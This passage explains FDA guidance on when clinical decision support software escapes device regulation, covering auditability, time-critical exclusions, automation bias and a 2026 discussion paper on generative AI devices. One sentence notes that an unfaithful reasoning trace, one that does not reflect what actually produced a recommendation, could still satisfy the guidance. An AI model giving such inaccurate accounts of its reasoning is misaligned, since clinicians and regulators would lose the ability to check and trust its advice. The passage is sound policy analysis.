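In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a lot of medical software as devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains which software for health professionals escapes this. The software has to meet four criteria from a 2016 law:

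1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion comes close to requiring that the software be auditable. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the sources behind a recommendation, such as guidelines "with the date or version", and describing in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The output should also flag missing data. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline's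 criteria. One example is software that lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient meets the guideline's conditions for each.

A rule-by-rule trace fits this description well. The recommendations on the fourth criterion don't mention a quotation for each fact or repeated runs, so the record above goes further. They also include no test of whether the logic shown to the clinician actually produced the recommendation, so an unfaithful trace could satisfy them. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

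A good reasoning trace doesn't exempt every tool from regulation as a medical device. GPT-4's advice in the radiology study relied on CT and MRI images, so a product like that would be a device however good its explanations were. The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a professional would have little time to review the basis for its advice. A program that checks for thunderclap headache would probably be excluded for this reason. Under the guidance, the agency doesn't intend to regulate software that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain if it meets the other conditions, but software that does the same for back pain after an injury remains a device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is "time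 critical".

Systems such as MedDEx return one treatment plan. Software that gives a specific treatment output normally fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Lung cancer rules often permit several options, so a system that returns a single plan might not qualify for this exception.

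The fourth criterion's weakness is that it addresses what clinicians can review, not whether they do. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment could see the images but still accepted many wrong suggestions. The FDA discusses this tendency, known as automation bias, but recommends only that developers test usability "in some cases".

The FDA is considering broader rules for language models. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is explicitly not guidance and proposes no change in policy. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, the paper suggests testing whether a device gives consistent results when runs are repeated, inputs are paraphrased or information is reordered. It also raises the questions of what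 should happen when a developer updates a model used in another company's device and whether audit logs are available. Innolitics also describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. This design is similar to letting code apply the rule.

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The audit record gives this view some support. A doctor can check one discharge score against one note, but can't tell from that check how often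 the model misreads such scores.
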